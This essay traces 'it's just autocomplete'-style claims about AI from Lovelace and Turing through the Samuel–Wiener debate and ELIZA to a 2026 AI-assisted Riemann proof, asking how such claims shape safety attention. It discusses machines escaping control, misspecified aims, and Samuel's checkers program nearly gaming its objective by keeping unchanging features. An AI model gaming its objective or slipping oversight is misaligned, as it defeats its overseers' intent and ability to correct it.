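# The history of "it's just X" claims about AI and their effect on attention to safety

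## What "it's just X" claims say about AI

An "it's just X" claim plays down a machine by describing how it works, such as saying that a chess program is just searching through moves or that a chatbot is just autocomplete. People made such claims about computers before anyone had built one, and others have made grand claims about them for nearly as long. Both kinds of claim matter to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, because people's beliefs about what a system can do affect how much they trust it and which dangers they prepare for.

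A recent case shows how confusing these claims can get. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had produced it with Anthropic's Claude models, as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) shared the news the same day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether an AI would still need several more years to prove it. "Stochastic parrots" is a phrase from 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them, and Aaronson was making fun of the phrase. Many readers missed the joke and scolded him for demeaning the machines.

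Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement. People still found reasons to play it down. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual ability) had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. Marcus also criticised the proof for being 250,000 pages long, but a day later Alpöge admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real one was 60,000. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was much less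 enthusiastic about the proof because no human being could claim to understand it, but it was also much more alarmed and called for urgent democratic oversight of AI companies.

A *deflationary claim* says that an AI system is less capable, less mind-like or less important than it seems. An *inflationary claim* credits a system with more ability, understanding or importance than the evidence supports, or than critics allow. Neither label settles whether a claim is true. For example, a pocket calculator really is just doing arithmetic. Philosophers use similar words more narrowly. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies them only to a dispute about minds, in which inflationists accept at least some talk of mental states in language models and deflationists reject all of it.

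Slogans of either kind can become *folk theories*, the informal accounts of how a technology works that people use to decide how to treat it. Professors have them too, because, as the psychologist Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the expertise of the person giving it. Lin adds that several famous slogans began as careful, limited arguments. "A blurry JPEG of the Web", for instance, was an analogy with the way image files lose detail when compressed. According to Lin, the trouble starts when people take such a phrase out of its argument and use it as a complete theory of the machine.

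### What a language model does

Most of the recent slogans are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Software cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, a task called *next-token prediction*. During training, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, a separate program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights to give that token a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. Training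 lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. To write, the system picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the run and repeats.

A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) describes asking GPT-2, a small, old model, who was president in 1880. GPT-2 treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued it with a bit of invented political history. Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward can come from human ratings or, as *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes, from software that checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Finally, companies build the model into products that let its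 output launch a search or run a program, then feed the result back as new input.

The Argument says it is false to describe today's chatbots as next-token predictors. Lin says the description is true, though limited, since every call to the model still yields probabilities for the next token. Lin's view is stronger. Chatbots still produce output one token at a time, but their training and the surrounding software have changed a great deal, and anyone who hears "autocomplete" and pictures a phone keyboard will miss both changes.

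### Four things that "just" can mean

Somebody who says "it's just autocomplete" may mean any of the following:

1. A description of mechanism: the system produces text token by token, using probabilities.
2. A limit on capability: there are things it cannot do, such as prove a hard theorem.
3. A denial of mind: it does not understand, want or feel anything.
4. A judgement of importance: it does not matter much, and people can safely ignore it.

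In practice, people combine these claims. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "produce writing not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. He was both describing the models' mechanism and denying that they think. The Argument objects that Harper has since promoted the essay as a rebuttal of the idea that AI will soon transform employment, which is a claim about capability and importance.

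Lin's own position shows that someone can accept some of the four claims and reject others. He accepts the claim about mechanism and most of the denial of mind, writing that current models have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions, and no conscious experience. But he rejects the limit on capability. One of his examples is GeneGPT, a language model connected to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although the model itself still only predicted tokens. He also rejects the judgement of importance, warning that people who treat these systems as mere parrots will understate the risks from their unreliability, their misuse and the scale of their use.

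There is nothing inconsistent in this. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the case with human behaviour, which one can explain in terms of nerve cells or beliefs, usually without rejecting either explanation. They add that "predict the next token" describes a great many different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a predictor has to supply the conclusion of a syllogism. Training on such examples may fail to teach a model logic, but it doesn't follow from the words "next-token prediction" that it will fail. Concluding that a system lacks an ability just because it can be described in low-level terms is what philosophers call the redescription fallacy.

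Still, mechanism is sometimes very good evidence. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they process text as tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct view of the letters. Mechanism also matters to claims that AI has no mind. If a model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain, its own report of pain is weak evidence that it feels any, because the training data are enough to explain the report. Grzankowski and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to talk of beliefs in machines, accept this point. Both arguments use a particular fact about the mechanism to support a particular conclusion, whereas calling a model "just X" provides no such argument by itself.

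### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Two named habits pull people's judgement of machines in opposite directions. One, the *AI effect*, is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Prospect magazine, made the same complaint: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

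The most famous version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is a misquotation. Douglas Hofstadter credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in a 1979 book. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler writes that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was criticizing human vanity, explaining that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

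O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates the variant "If it's useful, it isn't AI" to May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" to September 1982, and "If it works, it isn't AI" to 1984. Three well-known books attribute a similar line to John McCarthy, a founder of the field, but the earliest attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, after McCarthy had died.

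These sayings are weaker evidence than their popularity suggests. Several came from AI researchers, who had an interest in getting credit for their work, and nobody counted how often critics actually shifted their standards. Shifting a standard can also be justified. People once supposed that only a generally intelligent being could play excellent chess, and a program that plays excellent chess but can do nothing else is a good reason to drop that supposition.

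The Riemann proof is a harder case. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose a new definition on which a proof must be something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. They have a decent defence, even though changing the meaning of "prove" after a machine proves a theorem looks like the AI effect in its purest form. For most of history, they point out, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, so mathematicians didn't have to choose between certainty and understanding until now. One fair test for moved goalposts is whether people cared about the missing quality before a machine turned out to lack it, and mathematicians did care about understanding. "Empty" is harder to defend, because before November nobody knew for certain that the hypothesis is true.

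The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words resemble a person's. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Dillon (2019), in *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*, Hofstadter defined it in his 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". His toy example, reproduced by Harkness (2017) in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, is a bank customer who thinks the cash machine is grateful because its screen shows "THANK YOU". Hofstadter worried more about his colleagues, who would announce that a program had drawn an analogy between heat flow and water flow when all it had was a short list of entries like "Liquid (water)". Readers connected the word "water"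 with their own rich idea of water, though it was only an empty label in the program.

Using either term implies that someone has misjudged a machine. Diagnosing an ELIZA effect requires knowing how much understanding it is warranted to attribute to the system, and diagnosing an AI effect requires knowing that the task deserved to be called intelligent in the first place. The same person can also have both habits. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, found users who knew that the system was statistical but still explained its behaviour as they would a person's.

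### From a slogan to a mistake

*Safety attention* means the research, money, public concern and lawmaking aimed at preventing harm from AI. Some of it goes to present harms, such as false medical advice, leaked personal data or invented legal precedents. The rest goes to future catastrophe, above all the possibility that very capable systems escape human control. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* finds the same split in public debate, between the immediate effects of today's systems and hypothetical futures with superintelligent ones.

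The split matters because one claim can lower the first kind of attention and raise the second, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital manager comes to believe that chatbots are just autocomplete. She probably won't worry about a machine takeover, but she may become much stricter about letting a chatbot answer patients. An inflationary claim can do the opposite, drawing lawmakers' attention towards distant dangers and away from the chatbot in the hospital. Whether deflationary claims reduced attention to safety therefore depends on which kind of safety is meant.

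A slogan can do damage only if people believe it, misjudge what the system can do as a result, and then rely on the system wrongly or prepare wrongly for what comes next. Kempt and Lavie assert nearly all of this in two sentences, saying that people who think of language models as parrots might underestimate them, become more vulnerable to their risks, and feel less need for regulation. They offer no measurements to support this.

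Researchers have tested individual steps in this chain. For the first step, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effect described in its title, though the effects on how far people then relied on the system were less simple. For the later steps, *The Siren Song of LLMs* reports that users' folk theories shaped how easily a chatbot could manipulate them and whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

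People may ignore AI for reasons other than slogans. Someone may decide to ignore AI first and pick up "stochastic parrot" afterwards as a justification. Using AI may also influence people more than slogans do. In the experience of The Argument's columnist, how seriously people take AI depends mostly on whether their daily work has required or enabled them to use it. We can call a belief a misjudgement only if we know what AI systems could do when the person held it. Kempt and Lavie think the parrot image suited earlier language models and became wrong only for later ones that reason step by step.

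People have both overestimated and underestimated AI. American Heritage (2001) recalled that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, had promised machines capable of any human work by 1985, and itself concluded that thinking computers were now "far off". In the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM, the surprises began "coming on the upside". The table sorts some examples by the direction of the error and by its consequence. An error of reliance means trusting a system too much or too little when using it. An error of preparation means preparing for the wrong future, or for the right one at the wrong time. No one has shown that a slogan caused any of the errors in the table.

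| | Error of reliance | Error of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Underestimate** | In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 barely beat doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone beat the latter by 16 percentage points (Lin) | A dinner guest supposes that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is several years away, on the night before the announcement (Aaronson) |
| **Overestimate** | Court filings in *Mata v. Avianca* cite cases that an AI system had made up (Lin) | Simon's forecast gives society until 1985 to get ready for machines that can do all human work (American Heritage) |

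The doctors are the least certain entry. Their advantage over the control group was 2 points, small enough to be chance, but this may be because they had no good way of working with GPT-4, not because they underrated it. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, doctor and AI first judged each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. Lin credits the new routine for the improvement.

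## "Machines do only what they are told", 1843–1964

The oldest "it's just X" claim about computers is that they only follow orders. It goes back to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician. In 1843 she translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, and added notes that were longer than the article. In the last note she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

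Lovelace was trying to keep expectations reasonable, not to belittle the Engine. Shortly before the famous remark, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers and added that people who overrate a new thing tend to undervalue it once they find out they were wrong. In another note, she suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work with.

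Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), dividing "Lady Lovelace's objection" into two claims. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He thought this plainly false, since machines surprised him all the time, often because he had rushed his own calculations. He attributed the claim to the false assumption that a mind that has a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have little idea what it will do.

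A sceptic can reply that machines surprised Turing only because he was careless with his sums. Surprising somebody doesn't make a machine creative, and Turing did not expect his answer to silence his critics. But such surprises matter for safety whether or not machines are creative, because it is hard to stop a machine from doing harm if you can't foresee what it will do.

Three years earlier, in a lecture quoted in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018), Turing had explained why the slogan seemed so obvious. Earlier machines had very little storage, so there had been "no question of the machine having any discretion". He asked for "fair play", arguing that no human being adds very much to the body of knowledge and that we should not expect more of a machine. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, lists Turing's 1951 talks among the first warnings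 by computer scientists that such machines could endanger humanity. The next warning on its list is a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who also began by rejecting Lovelace's dictum.

### A checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, produced the best early evidence against the slogan but later defended it. He wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) and showed it on television in February 1956. In a 1959 paper in IBM's research journal, he recommended games as a "convincing demonstration for those who do not believe that machines can learn".

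To choose a move, the program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It gave each position it reached a score. Then it worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the best score for itself and that its opponent would pick the worst. The score was a weighted sum:

score = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

*P* is the program's advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Each *f* measures another feature of the board, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each *w* is the weight the program gives that feature. Samuel listed 38 features and left the program to determine which 16 to use, how much weight to give each, and even whether a feature was good or bad.

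It did this by checking its own predictions. If it scored a position at +2, but looking ahead after each side had moved gave +6, the first score was presumably too low. Features that had counted in the program's favour then needed more weight, and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign agreed with the sign of the error, gave the largest weight to the feature with the strongest correlation, and set the others in proportion. If a feature repeatedly ranked last, the program swapped it for one of the 22 in reserve.

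For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of its first test. After 15 to 21 games, fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the 28-game series observers called it better than average. Samuel then made the learning more stable and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the program had detected that many of the features started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting strengths as weaknesses or the reverse. According to Samuel, a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who programmed it.

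That person was not an expert, and the program had odd gaps. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. A later victory over the checkers player Robert Nealey made it more famous, but *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that an analysis with Chinook, a much stronger program of the 1990s, found the game was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then made a terrible blunder of its own, which Nealey failed to exploit.

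### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) used the checkers program to argue against an attitude he attributed to "the man in the street". Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Ordinary people, he wrote, assume that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. They infer that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, since they can step in and change its course whenever they like. For this reason, many had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and rejected the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

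This is a very early accusation that a deflationary claim was reducing attention to safety. Wiener didn't say how many people held the belief, or name anything they had failed to do because of it. He concentrated on showing that the belief was false.

His evidence was that checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, which was slower than Samuel had reported. He conceded that people had supplied the list of features, but the programs still showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

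Wiener then described two dangers, one of which was speed. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but that doesn't help if they understand it only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch isn't enough either, because the operators need to know in time that they should use it.

The other danger was a badly chosen aim. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Military planners would have to use war games to train a machine for nuclear war, since no country could survive enough real ones. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener compared this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a man wishes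 for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that we had better be sure that the purpose we give a machine is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. Anyone who disagrees, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a phrase missing from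 that version, "Wiener, to the contrary", which shows that Samuel was answering Wiener.

Samuel played down the idea that machines had a will of their own or posed a danger, but he expected them to become very capable. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for Fortune, that Samuel expected programs to one day modify their own rules, write programs for other machines, and even design more powerful successors. Samuel thought they would do so only after somebody had shown them how, so humans, as the originators, would stay on top. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

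### Does obedience make a machine safe?

Both men were right about the checkers program, because they could mean different things by "put in". Samuel put in the rule for changing the weights, but he couldn't have put in the weights themselves because he didn't know them. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, Wiener accepted that in one sense all the machine's unexpected intelligence had been "built into it by its designer and programmer". But he argued that if Samuel had also foreseen the habits it would develop, he should have had no difficulty beating it.

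But Wiener exaggerated when he talked of escaping control. Losing a game to the program put nobody in danger and didn't mean losing control of it. Samuel could test the program whenever he liked, restore an earlier set of weights and change its settings by hand, and he usually limited it to about 30 seconds a move. Wiener himself reported that Samuel started winning again after learning a little more about checkers. A year later, Burck reported that the program consistently beat Samuel, so perhaps it had improved too.

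Samuel's reply fails when aims are badly specified. He argued that a machine's aims come from its programmer, but Wiener's examples already assume this. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. Samuel's own paper contains a clearer example, in which the failure comes entirely from the programmer and learning makes it worse. Reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term makes the program try to lose its pieces, and, as Samuel noted, practice can then only improve its skill at giving them away.

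A footnote to the paper describes a subtler failure. The program learned by making its score for the present position agree with its score for later ones. It could have achieved perfect agreement by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, but it would have played hopelessly. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage, whose weight it could not alter. He could do so because checkers has a clear winner and everyone knows that having more pieces usually helps, whereas a similarly reliable measure is much harder to find for running a factory or fighting a war.

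Samuel's phrase "the intentions of the human programmer" also covers several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which starts from Wiener's warning, separates intentions from desires and values, and notes that a clearly expressed intention can still be misinformed or harmful. What a programmer writes may also differ from what they meant, and from what they would want on reflection. Samuel's argument shows at most that the machine will follow what the programmer wrote.

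His reply also doesn't address speed. A machine can carry out its programmer's aims faithfully and still act too fast for anyone to notice a mistake. But Wiener had little evidence for this concern beyond analogies and fables, and a program that waited for its opponent to move was a poor example of a machine acting too fast for people to oversee.

Samuel does have a good answer to another part of Wiener's article, where Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters and wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". Nothing in Samuel's checkers program supported either claim. The program had no goals beyond checkers, and a machine's ability to learn a game is no reason to think that it wants power.

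By 1964 Wiener was putting more of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", and that machines obviously wouldn't declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will", which Samuel could have agreed with. Yet Wiener also repeated his warning about aims, saying that a computer with the wrong criterion for victory could win a war technically and destroy everything. In 1960 he had criticized the public for underrating machines by supposing that they could do nothing original, but now he criticized "gadget worshipers" who overrated machines and wanted to leave decisions to them. Burck described a similar fear, that the computer's neat answers would tempt people to give up making important moral and social decisions themselves.

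### IBM and the "quick moron"

The historian Pamela McCorduck thought that IBM, which sold computers and employed Samuel, had its own reasons to like the slogan. Her account, from her book *Machines Who Think*, is reproduced in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. She writes that shareholders asked IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why he was wasting money on game-playing programs, and that sales executives worried customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. The company therefore made "a deliberate decision" to run a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". McCorduck adds that Lovelace's dictum became "a sort of slogan of the backlash".

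If this is right, a company spread a deflationary claim to calm fears about its own product, whereas the industry is usually accused of exaggerating. But the evidence is thin, because McCorduck was writing some twenty years after the events, and the passage names no executive who made the decision and no advertisement that carried the message. The NCCU article is also unreliable about what happened next. It says Samuel left to join IBM's competitors in Europe, but he published as an IBM employee in 1962, and in 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research.

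Other sources support parts of the story. Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer who spent company time on checkers. He attributed this to the company's dislike of waste and did not mention frightened customers. He did much of the work in his own time, and test crews let him use idle machines from 11 at night until 7 in the morning. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline in which IBM experts say that electronic brains offer no threat of taking over man's world. People at IBM certainly did reassure the public, but it is unclear whether this was part of a planned campaign or simply what they believed. IBM also published Samuel's paper on a machine that beat its programmer, which would be a strange choice if the company wanted everyone to think its computers were morons.

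Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, collected the common arguments against intelligent machines in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. One of these arguments was that a machine does only what its programmer tells it. Armer preferred to place people and machines on a continuum of intelligence with many dimensions, where a machine might be ahead on one dimension and far behind on another. He wanted sceptics to tolerate research on the question, even if they remained unconvinced. Armer feared that dismissive attitudes would hold back the building of intelligent machines, while Wiener feared that they would leave people unprepared for the machines once they were built.

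### Samuel's second look at Wiener

Wiener died in March 1964. Samuel (1981) returned to their disagreement in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Samuel attributed this "complacency" partly to Wiener's belief that the computer would always be severely limited because it was so much less compact and complex than the brain. Wiener had written in 1952 that the machine's dangers came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will.

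Wiener's low estimate of computers apparently went together with a low estimate of their dangers, the same mistake he later accused the public of making. Samuel had no wish to help the alarmists, which makes his testimony more interesting, but it is one man's reading of another after 29 years. Wiener had also already warned of one danger. In a 1949 draft article for The New York Times, which Freethink quotes, he wrote that machines would carry out the requests we actually make, "not what we ought to ask them to do". His low estimate of computers seems to have kept him from fearing machines with purposes of their own, but he still feared that people would give machines bad instructions.

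Samuel had not changed his mind about the later warnings. He called them an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to human progress. But by 1981 hardly any of the learning machines Wiener had warned about were in use, so two decades without a disaster were weak evidence about machines that can learn. In his 1983 talk Samuel complained that learning was "still not noticeable" in AI systems, and admitted that he had "completely missed the mark" when he predicted in 1964 that computers would learn from experience and converse freely with people within twenty years.

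## ELIZA and its maker's warning, 1964–1976

In 1964, the year Samuel predicted that people would soon converse freely with computers, Joseph Weizenbaum began work on a program that seemed to hold a conversation. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called it ELIZA, after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a duchess. A user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the typewriter printed the reply on the same sheet of paper.

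Wiener had complained that people who belittled computers would be careless about them. Weizenbaum belittled his own program, but by 1976 he was using his low opinion of computers as a reason to be more careful with them.

### How ELIZA replied

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules for turning a sentence that contains each keyword into a reply. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the procedure in enough detail for other programmers to copy it:

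1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords. On the way it makes fixed swaps, such as "your" for "my".
2. If it finds several keywords, it uses the one with the highest rank, a number set by the script's author.
3. It tries that keyword's *decomposition rules* in order. Each rule is a template that cuts the sentence into numbered parts if it fits.
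4. It builds a reply with a *reassembly rule*, which combines some of those parts with ready-made words. A template usually has several reassembly rules, and the program takes them in turn to avoid repeating itself.
5. If it finds no keyword, it usually prints a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON".

Weizenbaum's worked example was "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits this into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part. The program drops the first part, puts "hate" in the gap and prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't depend on what "hate" means, so "It seems that you refrigerate me" would produce "What makes you think I refrigerate you".

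The example is slightly simplified. In the DOCTOR script printed at the end of Weizenbaum's paper, the program swaps the pronouns during the scan, so by this stage the sentence reads "It seems that I hate you" and matches the template (0 I 0 YOU). The first reply listed for that template is "WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU", and the wording in the worked example is third.

Ranking keywords helped the program pick the more promising part of a sentence. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I", such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you", would be dull. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have somebody in mind, so the program could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" had the highest rank, 50, and the first reply to either was "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

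Whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program also stored a second reply for later. In the paper's sample conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her "come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had prepared this question before she mentioned bullies and would have given it in response to any message without a keyword, though it looks like a therapist's insight.

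### Why a therapist?

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know "almost nothing of the real world". A program posing as a travel agent would have been exposed at once. But if you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

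Weizenbaum explained that the speaker supplies most of the apparent understanding, by crediting the other party with knowledge and insight and then interpreting each reply accordingly. The program could express sympathy, as in "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED", because "depressed" was on a list of four words, along with "sad", "unhappy" and "sick".

### A paper meant to spoil the magic

The 1966 paper opens with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". Once somebody explains a program's workings plainly enough, Weizenbaum wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do this to ELIZA, adding that "few programs ever needed it more". At the end of the paper he called ELIZA, "in the coldest possible light", a translating processor,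 meaning a program that turns expressions in one language into expressions in another by rule.

This is the AI effect that McCorduck complained about, except that here the program's author wanted it, and with good reason. Calling a program "just rules" usually leaves open what the rules can do, but Weizenbaum had set out the rules, and anyone could see that they took no account of the meaning of "hate". He also proposed a test. He wrote that the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears shows understanding, and that merely keeping a conversation going does not. ELIZA could not pass because it discarded nearly all of its input.

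Weizenbaum had held such views since at least 1962. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reproduces part of his article from that year, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", which described a simple strategy for a five-in-a-row board game. He wrote that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He suggested measuring the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

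Weizenbaum was less severe in 1967 than in 1976. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, he argued that no person ever understands another completely, so it is unfair to demand complete understanding from a machine. A new version of ELIZA could store facts and calculate. Using a script by his colleague Edwin Taylor, it questioned a student about how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. Weizenbaum concluded that the programs in his examples had "understood what they were being told".

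### What people did with it

The program is well documented. Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of it among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021, and Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). This version lacks some features described in the 1966 paper but can hold a conversation. How people reacted to ELIZA in the 1960s is much less certain, because the evidence is mostly stories, most of them Weizenbaum's.

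In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, without saying how many. He told the story about his secretary a year later. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, he wrote, and of course knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum called this an anecdote and offered it as proof of the program's success.

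Later versions of the story are darker. IEEE Spectrum writes that the secretary "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave and that this troubled him more than anything else. It adds, without giving a source, that users kept confiding in ELIZA even after he had explained how it worked. Weizenbaum's tone had also changed by 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In passages that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that he was "startled" by how deeply people became involved with the program and that short exposures to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry dates the second remark to 1967, but it is not in Weizenbaum's paper from that year, in which he showed no such alarm.

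The secretary may have made her request simply because she disliked having her boss read over her shoulder, as most people would while writing in a diary, so it doesn't show that she was deluded. Weizenbaum had also been telling new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were really talking to one, and never step out of the role. Users who then spoke to the computer as if it were a person were following his instructions.

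McCorduck saw a more striking case in 1965, while working as an assistant at Stanford University. *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (McCorduck, 2020) describes how Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, asked to see a similar program there. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. When the program asked about his family, he confided his worries about his wife and children while several people watched. Yershov certainly knew what a computer was. But McCorduck published this account more than fifty years later, and she leaves open whether he was serious, writing that he was "playing (or not)" with the program.

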